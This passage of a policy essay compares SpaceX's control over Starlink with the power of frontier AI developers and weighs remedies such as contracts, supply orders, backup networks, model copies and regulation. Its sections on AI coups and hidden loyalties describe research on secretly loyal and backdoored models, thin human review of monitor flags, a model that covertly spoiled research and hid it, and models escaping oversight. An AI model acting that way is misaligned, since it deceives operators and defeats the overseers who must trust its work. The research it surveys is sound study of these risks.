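The best argument for relying on insiders is that they know what is happening and can act in time. Weeks after the Starshield slowdown of October 2026, members of Congress were still asking SpaceX who had ordered it. A director with enough authority could have demanded the company's logs the same day. Insiders may also be needed to resist a government. If the White House did order the slowdown, as Reuters' sources said, American officials could not have been relied on to prevent it.

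However, a company's owners design its internal checks and can often weaken them later. Ukrainian soldiers have no vote at SpaceX, and no trustee or director has to hear them. In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Failing to keep him out gave them a motive to blame the structure, but they had also tried harder than almost anyone to make an internal check work.

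Public bodies fail too, as defenders of self-governance can point out. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, declined to investigate. Such failures are a good reason to have both internal and public checks, but they don't make a board a substitute for a court or a regulator.

OpenAI's arrangement suggests how internal and external checks can work together. The foundation's powers are internal, but two state attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the terms they negotiated. Anthropic's mission has no comparable outside enforcer, because Delaware law leaves it to shareholders to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. SpaceX has no internal check for an outsider to enforce, so any restraint on Musk would have to come from customers, courts or regulators, or from a government that bought shares or obtained a seat on the board.

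## Whether AI gives a company more power than satellites do

SpaceX has already exercised state-like power, meaning the ability to decide matters normally left to governments. When Musk reportedly cut Starlink coverage around Kherson in 2022, he affected the course of a battle. He needed only a network that soldiers relied on and engineers willing to switch it off. Anthropic had a milder version of this power in 2026, when it chose which banks and agencies could use Mythos to check their own systems.

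Some researchers think AI could give a company's leaders much more power than satellites do, even enough to control a government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three dangers: AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, a developer could build a hidden loyalty into its models, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

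### People who can refuse

Anyone trying to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and technicians to keep the phones and electricity working. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect sufficiently capable AI to remove this check, because leaders could replace people with systems that obey only them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, that today's autocracies need people to carry out repression, and that there are often limits to what those people will do. He fears that automated weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button", and that a handful of people could run an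 army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

Technology companies also depend on employees who can refuse to do the work. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) recalls how Google's employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis attributes such successes partly to the shortage of people with the right skills, which gives them bargaining power. OpenAI's staff used the same power in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back. A threat to resign will be less effective if AI can do most of the work.

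No army has replaced its soldiers with AI, so this part of the argument is still a forecast. The check that AI would remove, people's ability to refuse orders, may also be weaker than the argument implies. SpaceX's engineers could have refused the Kherson order, but they reportedly carried it out. People are more likely to refuse a plainly monstrous order, such as firing on a crowd, than an order to change a setting on a map thousands of kilometres from the front.

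### A loyalty that nobody discloses

A government that automates its army or its offices will probably buy the models from a developer, and those models might serve someone other than the government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users about it. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model.

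Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* distinguishes secret loyalty from two other kinds of hidden objective. A model with an ideological bias slants its answers in one political direction. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, then takes some covert action. A secretly loyal model needs no trigger, because it favours its principal whenever it can. A backdoor might make a drone ignore its commander after it receives a code word, while a secret loyalty might lead a model to favour one supplier slightly in a thousand procurement memos.

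Developers are well placed to do this because they choose the examples and rewards that shape a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares possible attackers and notes that terrorists might have to settle for planting material in public datasets, whereas an insider has direct access to the training data and machines. A chief executive would not need to break in. The paper lists criminal prosecution as the main risk to an insider, but that would do little to deter someone who expects to control the prosecutors.

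Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who only question a model and read its answers can miss them. These were demonstrations, and there seems to be no public case of a developer deliberately training a secret loyalty into a product. The closest case is a deployed frontier model that, according to Kwon and colleagues, consistently checked one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

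The description fits xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users noticed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and immigration. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its owner, and the company changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is true, nobody designed Grok to favour the man who controlled the company, but it did. The searches were visible to users. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions in training, it would not have needed to search for them, and the bias would have been harder to notice.

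A company that planted a loyalty in its AI would have to keep its staff quiet, and large companies leak. This protection is weakening as AI takes over more of the work, because a conspirator would have fewer colleagues to persuade or deceive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them.

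Kwon and colleagues still think developers and governments can deal with the threat, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor who suspects such a loyalty could, for example, give the model the same case twice with only the names changed and check whether it favors one person or company.

### How a small lead could grow

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. At OpenAI, agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). By November, OpenAI was using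 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Research effort can grow faster than research progress, because the steps that nobody has sped up limit the whole process. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few human tasks therefore speeds up research the most, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing those over too. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to release.

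Actual progress has sped up by less than these multiples. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought Anthropic's internal AI had probably contributed.

If better models speed up research, the leading company benefits first. Amodei calls the result a "runaway advantage", though he mainly worries about an authoritarian country getting it. Anthropic made the commercial version of the argument in May 2026, writing that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". It has an interest in making investors and American officials believe this. But some warnings go against the interests of those who make them. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily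 and for mandatory safety rules.

### Armies, courts and electricity

States have armies, courts, land and power stations, and AI companies have none of these. A data centre is a large building that needs a lot of electricity, and the police can enter it. Amodei partly accepts this argument. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors that might use AI to seize power, below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", and that much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

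Amodei runs one of these companies, so he has a motive to rank governments above them. His ranking also supports a ban on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he says that AI companies deserve close scrutiny and that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for them. Even without an army, a company could, for example, manipulate its millions of users through its products.

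Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the reply. An export-control order against foreign users led it to switch off two models the same day, and when the Pentagon excluded it from defence work, it could only sue. A company that tried to take over the United States by itself would presumably fare worse.

The reply is weaker once the state's own forces run on a company's models. If AI that is secretly loyal to its maker has replaced soldiers and officials, the company controls the state's army and doesn't need its own. The argument therefore depends heavily on the loyalty of the models. The danger also depends on decisions that governments have yet to make. A country that keeps people in command, or buys from several suppliers, would be much harder to capture this way.

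The state's advantages also do little for foreign customers. Ukraine's army and courts were no help against a company based in the United States. A European ministry that rents an American model is in the same position.

A company might also work with its government instead of against it. In their introduction to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Atal and colleagues note Taggart and Schindler's point that states often conscript technology companies into national security projects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company executives. A president who had exclusive access to the best models and a developer willing to adjust them would have both the legal authority and the technical means. On this view, AI may add more power to the American government than to any company it regulates.

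A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because few people would be left to control it, and might then lose power to the AI. This risk is a good reason for an ambitious executive not to attempt a takeover, but it gives everyone else more reason to worry, since even a failed attempt could leave nobody in control.

### Rivals a few months behind

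Competition protects customers better against AI developers than it has against SpaceX. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed, meaning their developers did not release the parameters, but the next four were open-weight or about to be. A customer who loses access to a closed model can therefore run a slightly weaker one without anyone's permission.

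How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what the customer needs. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models in overall ability. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than general ability, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

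A constant lag can still conceal a growing difference in ability. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. From METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The ratio between the two is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

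2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

So the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models could. If progress became twice as fast and open-weight models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be 2^(4.4 / 2.75), or about 3. Open-weight models would then be much weaker relative to closed ones at any given moment, despite the same delay. Whether this happens depends on how far AI speeds up its own development. Mozilla's figures so far suggest the opposite, because they show the task length for open-weight models doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

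These comparisons also measure lags from public releases. Developers use their newest models internally first, so outsiders are further behind than the published lags suggest. For Mythos Preview, the extra delay was some weeks of internal use, plus the months that Anthropic then kept it from the public. If a company stopped releasing its best models, rivals might not know how far behind they were.

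Customers also cannot count on a steady supply of open-weight models. Developers may stop releasing them, and the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. If the supply stopped, customers would keep the copies they already had, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

### Satellites and AI side by side

| Feature | Starlink | Frontier AI models |
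|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One dominant network of 11,100 satellites; its rival OneWeb has a little over 600 | Several developers, with open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind |
| Time to switch | Years, for a customer that needs the same coverage | Hours for simple work over the internet; apparently over six months for Claude in Pentagon systems |
| Copying | Customers can't copy a constellation | Customers can copy an open-weight model and run it indefinitely, but not one they rent |
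| Visibility of a restriction | Users notice a lost connection, but may not learn who caused it | Users notice a refusal, but may miss a weaker or slanted answer |
| Range of uses | Mainly communication, with some positioning and reconnaissance | Writing, analysis, software, research and advice, and possibly command of weapons |
| Dependence on the home state | American launch sites, licences and contracts | Chips, electricity and data centres; American permission to serve foreigners when export controls apply |

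SpaceX is better placed than an AI developer to cut a customer off. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink in 2022 and still had none in 2026, whereas a business that loses Claude can usually try GPT or Gemini the same afternoon. SpaceX's advantage would shrink if one AI developer pulled far ahead of the others, or if customers built a single model so deeply into their work that replacing it took months.

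Having several suppliers also gives a customer less protection when they share a government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June could apply to all three, and a foreign customer that had spread its business among them would lose access to them all at once. It would be left with open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese. Those can't be cut off, but they might have been secretly trained to serve someone else's interests. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a buyer can't easily find out what a model was trained on.

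An AI developer can influence a wider range of things than a satellite operator can. SpaceX can delay or block a general's message, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite one that the army has encrypted itself. An AI model may have drafted that message and summarised the reports the general relied on. Policy Gradients observes that frontier models already shape what policymakers read, draft and decide. A company that can affect all three has a kind of power that no satellite operator has, even if its customers are free to leave.

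### A speed cap and a slightly worse answer

Ukrainian units noticed the speed cap of October 2026 within hours. The defence ministry soon had a figure for it, which was easy to measure because a terminal worked at 150 km/h and failed at 170. Kyiv spent weeks trying to find out who was responsible, but it knew from the start that its drones were losing their connection.

Suppose instead that a ministry rents a model to look for flaws in its software. The model normally finds 90% of them, but the supplier quietly replaces it with a version that finds 85%. The reports look the same as before, and nobody at the ministry notices the missed flaws because the ministry relied on the model to find them. It may learn of one months later, when an intruder uses it, but even then the obvious explanation is that no tool finds every flaw.

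The ministry could test the model on software with known flaws, but to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have to try each version on about 700 flaws. For a drop from 90% to 89%, it would need nearly 15,000. Testing both versions on the same flaws would take fewer, but a customer that rents a model often can't go back to the old version. If the supplier weakened the model only for one country's power stations, a test that left out power stations would miss the change.

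Even an honest supplier can fail to notice that its AI has become worse. In August 2025, software faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. The company later said that it had at first struggled to distinguish complaints from normal variation, and that its own tests had missed the problem. Models can also conceal damage without any instruction from their makers. In an Anthropic experiment, a model secretly spoiled research it objected to, let the work look successful, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly.

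None of this proves that a supplier has ever deliberately weakened a model for a customer it disliked. Doing so secretly would also be a poor way to apply pressure, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. An executive who wanted Ukraine to stop bombing refineries would get more from a visible speed cap than from worse answers that nobody noticed. Hidden degradation is more useful for sabotage, or for favouring one side without having to defend the choice.

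The risk of discovery should also deter a supplier with competitors, since customers who caught it cheating could leave quickly. But this depends on customers checking, which they can do by giving the same questions to models from two developers and investigating the disagreements. A customer with its own copy of a model is safer still, because the model doesn't change after the customer tests it. The Pentagon has that protection with Claude, though it must repeat the tests for each new version, and they could miss a carefully hidden loyalty.

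### The company that governed India

Private companies have held state-like power before. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, which European governments chartered to trade with Asia. The English company received its charter in 1600 and over time gained the power to make treaties, govern territory, run courts and wage war. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant". Like space companies today, the East India Companies mixed commercial and national aims, operated where law was weak, and dominated their markets.

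The comparison is most useful for what it shows about the companies' home governments. Britain and the Netherlands were rivals, and each was reluctant to restrain its own company for fear of helping the other's. Politicians also had money at stake. An inquiry in the 1690s found that the English company was bribing members of Parliament, nearly a quarter of whom held its stock. When a banking crisis threatened the company in 1772, leading figures believed its collapse would ruin the empire. The Dutch company undermined its own government's attempts to make peace with Portugal.

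Marcuzzi and Terzi see the same reluctance in America's competition with China over space, and suggest in passing that it may extend to AI. Reis makes a similar argument about AI directly: states often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The US government acted twice against Anthropic, one of America's best AI developers, but has taken no comparable action against SpaceX. The simplest explanation is that it could replace Anthropic with OpenAI but had no replacement for SpaceX. If so, a government's willingness to restrain one of its own companies depends on how many others can do the same work, and an AI company that gets far ahead of its rivals will be harder to restrain.

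The parallel with the colonial companies has limits. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that outer space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. Atal and colleagues point out that the colonial companies also kept their own armies, whereas today's technology founders work through the state. The historian William Dalrymple puts the English East India Company's army at about 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's own. A letter from London took months to reach Calcutta, so the company's officers could start a war before their directors heard of it, whereas Anthropic obeyed an order from Washington within hours.

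The comparison with the East India Company fits better for people outside the home country. The people of Bengal could not vote for the Parliament that renewed the company's charter, and Ukrainians cannot vote for the Congress that oversees SpaceX. An AI developer's foreign customers are in the same position, though they are far freer to leave than the people of Bengal were.

Britain took over the English company's territories only in 1858. Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute this to the problems that had built up under its rule, including famine, debt and diplomatic trouble. The immediate cause was a rebellion the year before, which began when Indian soldiers in the company's army turned on their officers. The company had governed India with troops who could refuse to serve it, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to remove that check on power.

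## What governments can do, and what carries over to AI

Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude from the history of the East India Companies that governments tend to reform a dominant supplier only after a crisis, at high cost. They advise setting rules before commercial practices become established. A government that depends on SpaceX or on an AI developer can write a better contract, compel supply, arrange a substitute or seek part ownership. Most of these remedies shift some control from the company to a government, usually the American one. They help Ukraine, or a European ministry that rents an American model, only when that government is on their side.

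### Better contracts

A contract is the cheapest remedy. It can specify where the service must work and at what speed, how much notice the supplier must give before changing it, and which official must approve any restriction. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Pentagon's contract for Ukraine named anyone who had to approve a speed cap.

A stronger contract would require a named Pentagon official to sign any restriction that covers a whole area or all fast-moving terminals, and would entitle Ukraine to a copy the same day. SpaceX would still sometimes have to act alone, for instance to disconnect a terminal that Russian troops had captured. The contract could let it block individual terminals immediately and impose a wider emergency limit that lapses after a day unless the official confirms it. SpaceX could still break these rules, but Ukraine could much more easily find out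 who had ordered a cutoff.

Compensation deters a supplier only if the contract sets it high. Commercial suppliers often limit it to the fee for the days of service lost. Suppose an army pays $50 million a year, roughly what Poland said it was paying for Ukraine's Starlink, and loses its connection for ten days. It would get back about $1.4 million, which is less than 0.01% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. A penalty large enough to deter SpaceX would have to reflect what the army stands to lose, and SpaceX would charge more to accept it, or refuse.

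Ukraine gets Starshield through the US government, so it would also need a contract that it could enforce itself. Such a contract could protect a foreign army if Musk changed his mind, but an American export-control order would still override SpaceX's promises, as one overrode Anthropic's arrangements with its customers in June 2026.

Few customers can make SpaceX accept such terms. India could set strict conditions because it controlled entry to a huge market, but those conditions did not oblige Starlink to keep serving the country. AI customers have a better chance because they can switch to a rival. They also need terms that satellite users don't. A ministry should be able to keep one version of a model for a fixed period, since a supplier that can replace the model at will can weaken the service without interrupting it. Before signing, the ministry should also learn which requests the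 developer has trained the model to refuse.

"All lawful uses", the term the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, deals with neither problem. It lets the customer use the model for any lawful purpose but doesn't oblige the developer to keep it running, leave it unchanged or deliver the next version. Developers have good reason to resist a guarantee without exceptions, because they may need to stop someone who is using a model to break into a power grid. A contract could allow an immediate cutoff for serious misuse and require an independent review of the cutoff within days.

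### Ordering a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. Its definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign nations, so a president could probably have used it to restore Ukraine's service. The criminal penalty for wilful refusal is mild, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

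The act works best when the government wants something the company already sells, because federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order for a service it does not perform. SpaceX already connects terminals moving faster than 160 km/h, so an order to lift the cap would cover a service it already provides. It is much less certain that the act could make a developer retrain a model to do what it now refuses. No court has ruled on this, because the Pentagon did not carry out its threat to compel Anthropic. An order also can't make unwilling researchers do good work. They could keep an existing model running under protest, but the government would need their cooperation to get a better one.

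The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a broader power over satellites. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or a national emergency, the president may close radio stations within American jurisdiction or let a government department control them, with fair compensation for the owners. The power probably covers Starlink's satellites and its American ground stations, because SpaceX runs them under US radio licences. No president seems to have used it on a satellite network. A department in control of the network could set the geofences itself. The act is much less useful for AI, because a model isn't a radio station. A president might be able to use it against the networks that connect a data centre to its customers, but closing those would cut the customers off.

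Both laws depend on the president's willingness to use them. On 22 October, with the speed cap still in force, Krugman (2026) pointed out in *It's Time to Take Starlink Away from Elon Musk* that Trump could demand the return of Ukraine's access but had not. A president could also use the Communications Act against Ukraine, since it allows him to close stations to preserve American neutrality.

### A second network

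The European Union is building its own constellation, IRIS², for governments, armed forces and emergency services. ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* (2026) reports that an agreement signed on 7 August added 66 satellites to the plan, for a total of 348. The additional satellites will raise secure government capacity within the EU by 60%.

The network will cost about €15.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Europe expands its Starlink rival to 348 satellites*. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Созвездие IRIS2 переходит в фазу строительства* that this is almost 50% more than the earlier budget. Eutelsat is investing about €3.4 billion and another operator, SES, up to €1.35 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Europe's IRIS² Starlink rival moves to deployment* (2026). Poland has committed €656 million, Hungary €500 million, and Spain between €1.6 billion and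 €2 billion. Some of the rest has to come from the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, and Euronews' *Europe’s satellite sovereignty ambitions face EU funding test* (2026) treats that as a test of the whole plan.

| Network | Who controls it | Satellites | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX | 11,100 | Now |
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, whose largest shareholder is the French state | Just over 600, with 900 more planned | Now |
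| IRIS² | The EU, through a 12-year contract with three operators | 348 planned | First launches in 2029, first services around 2030 |
| Ukraine's own network | Ukraine | About 100 planned | First satellite in orbit |

Starlink already has about 32 times as many satellites as IRIS² will have. But Stanciuc notes that IRIS² is not meant for consumer broadband, and a reserve network only has to carry the traffic a government can't do without. IRIS² should let command posts communicate, but it probably couldn't support the way Ukraine now fights, because live video from thousands of drones takes far more capacity.

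An army that switches satellite networks also has to replace its terminals. Owen (2026), in *The billionaires who can switch off a war*, points out that Starlink terminals don't work with OneWeb, so Ukraine would have to replace thousands of them in frontline units. Eutelsat's terminals may still be too big for small drones. An army that wants a usable reserve therefore has to buy a second set of equipment, train with it and pay for the service before it is needed.

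According to Altman, Ukrainian officials acknowledge that the country's own network won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. Ukraine would still need permission to use IRIS², but from European governments instead of American ones, since Norway and Iceland are the only countries outside the EU that take part so far. Ukraine may well prefer that, and having two networks subject to different governments would be safer than relying on either one alone.

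### Keeping a copy of the model

A backup supply is easier to arrange for AI than for satellite networks, because a government can keep its own copy of a model. The Pentagon's copies of Claude kept running after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The government has to pay for enough computing power to run the model, and the developer has to trust it to protect its copy from theft. Developers may trust the Pentagon with a copy but refuse to give one to a small foreign ministry.

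A third party could instead hold the copy in escrow and release it if the developer withdrew its service. Software buyers already use escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's bankruptcy. Export controls could still stop an American developer from sending the copy abroad, so a foreign ministry would want it stored in its own country before any dispute began.

Governments can use open-weight models without such an agreement. A ministry can install one today as a reserve and test it on the ministry's own work every few months, though it will be somewhat weaker than the best closed models. A country could also fund a domestic developer. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, raises the French company Mistral as a possible answer to threats to Europe's AI sovereignty. A domestic developer is subject to local courts, but it needs imported chips and would have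 to keep spending heavily to stay close to the leading American companies.

The Pentagon has chosen to use several AI suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google have signed agreements covering their AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. This makes it harder for any one company to obstruct the military by refusing a contract term. But it also gives SpaceX, which already sells the Pentagon launches and satellite service, another product it could withhold.

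If a developer can't switch off a copy of its AI, it can't supervise that copy either, as with the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Americans who fear government surveillance more than an interrupted service might prefer the developer to keep some control.

### Taking Starlink from Musk

Krugman wants the US government to take Starlink away from Musk, through temporary nationalisation if nothing else works. He argues that property rights have never included a right to act against the national interest, which elected representatives should define. If Lockheed Martin stopped supporting Taiwan's F-16s as part of a business deal with China, he writes, Washington would order it to resume and would take control if it refused. In October 2022, the journalist David Frum had called for a plan to nationalise Starlink quickly if Musk cut Ukraine off, according to Kornick's *Elon Musk's company should be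 'nationalized' for Ukraine, Atlantic writer argues*.

Krugman's precedent for a temporary takeover of Starlink is Montgomery Ward, an American retailer and manufacturer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, rejected a wartime labour settlement. In April 1944 President Roosevelt had troops seize its main Chicago plant and carry Avery out of his office. But Roosevelt relied largely on a wartime labour law that has since expired. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Communications Act may provide that authority for Starlink, so the legal case for a takeover could be stronger than Krugman's precedent suggests.

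The political case for nationalisation is weaker. Krugman concedes that Trump may have told Musk to slow the service. If he did, nationalising Starlink would give control of it to the man who ordered the slowdown. It would also remove the one person who might refuse such an order, though given Musk's record, Ukraine has little reason to count on him to refuse.

A permanent takeover would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation. SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion at its listing price. Starlink alone would cost less, but its new owner would have to keep buying SpaceX launches to replace worn-out satellites.

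A special share would cost far less. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in SpaceX could require the company to get government consent before restricting an ally's service. An ordinary board seat would be weaker because Musk controls the votes, but a government director could at least ask to see the records. Government ownership can also make a company more useful to a state that wants to hide its role. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that the chartered companies, some of which had kings as major shareholders, let states project power cheaply and with plausible deniability.

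Sharing ownership among several governments would make that harder. Satellite communication began roughly this way with Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964. Members' ownership shares came to depend on how much they used the network, so its biggest customers had votes. But many owners can be slow to agree, and Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001, partly so that it could compete with private rivals. SpaceX does not need to sell governments a share, so they would have to require one as a condition of licences or contracts.

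### A duty to keep serving

Congress could impose a duty to serve without changing who owns the network. American telephone companies are common carriers, which means they must accept any reasonable request for service and may not discriminate unreasonably. They also need a regulator's permission to "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community, and a speed cap would surely count as impairment. But a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that internet providers are not common carriers, so these duties don't apply to Starlink's internet service. Congress could change the law to impose them, but it would also have to extend the protection to allies abroad.

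Requiring AI developers to serve everyone would be dangerous. It would have forced Anthropic to give Mythos to attackers on the same day as the people repairing software. A narrower duty could cover existing customers that run essential services. The developer would have to give them notice, written reasons and an appeal before withdrawing a model, except in urgent cases of misuse. Some developers might then turn away hospitals and utilities because it would be difficult to drop them later. A notice period just long enough to install a substitute would reduce that risk.

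Alina Utrata argues on Verfassungsblog that more state oversight may not solve the problem. She cites the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to his Microsoft email account after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and the United States sanctioned the prosecutor. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. Because companies like SpaceX hold political power, Utrata wants people to govern them democratically instead of leaving them to chief executives who behave like minor monarchs.

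Utrata recognises that the hard part is deciding who votes. If only Americans or employees did, the result would be what she calls an "imperial corporate democracy", and Ukrainian soldiers would still have no say. If every subscriber had a vote, millions of households would outvote an army that needs the network to survive. She offers no design that solves this, but her argument exposes a gap in Krugman's plan, since elected American officials don't represent most of the people a Starlink cutoff could harm.

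### American AI rules

American AI policy mostly addresses models that do harm, and offers little to a customer who loses access to one. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

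The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a pact on company self-regulation. None of the reported terms concern customers' access. Board oversight would do little at SpaceX, because Musk can replace the directors. Outside auditors could be more useful if they were allowed to check whether a company had secretly given one customer a weaker model.

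Congress is considering three stricter proposals, none of which had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
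- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. The original July version required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

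None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would stop a developer from cutting off a user. They could lead to more refusals, because a regulator that blocks a model also denies it to customers. Liability for harm gives a developer another reason to drop risky customers, without encouraging it to keep those that depend on it.

Safety groups have asked for much the same. In September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI 2026). Its letter cites incidents over the summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, but the coalition did not ask for protection against cutoffs. Putting oversight first is reasonable, since a model that breaks into other people's systems can hurt people who never chose to rely on it. But a law that deals only with that danger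 would leave dependent customers as exposed to cutoffs as they are now.

A regulator that can block models could also abuse its power. The administration already runs a voluntary review of frontier models under rules it has kept confidential. On 9 September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on Trump to publish them, objecting to a secret process that gives the government priority access. The secrecy makes it hard for developers to challenge the rules, which they aren't allowed to discuss openly, and keeps foreign customers from planning around them. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to go to court would make abuse harder, though Anthropic's lawsuits show that judges can take months and then disagree.

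Congress could protect customers with fairly small additions to these bills. The bills could require a developer to report within a day whenever it deliberately withdraws or weakens a model that a hospital, a utility or an allied army relies on, and to say who ordered the change. The report should go to the customer as well as the regulator, because if the White House had given the order, a report sent only to the Commerce Department would stay within the same administration.
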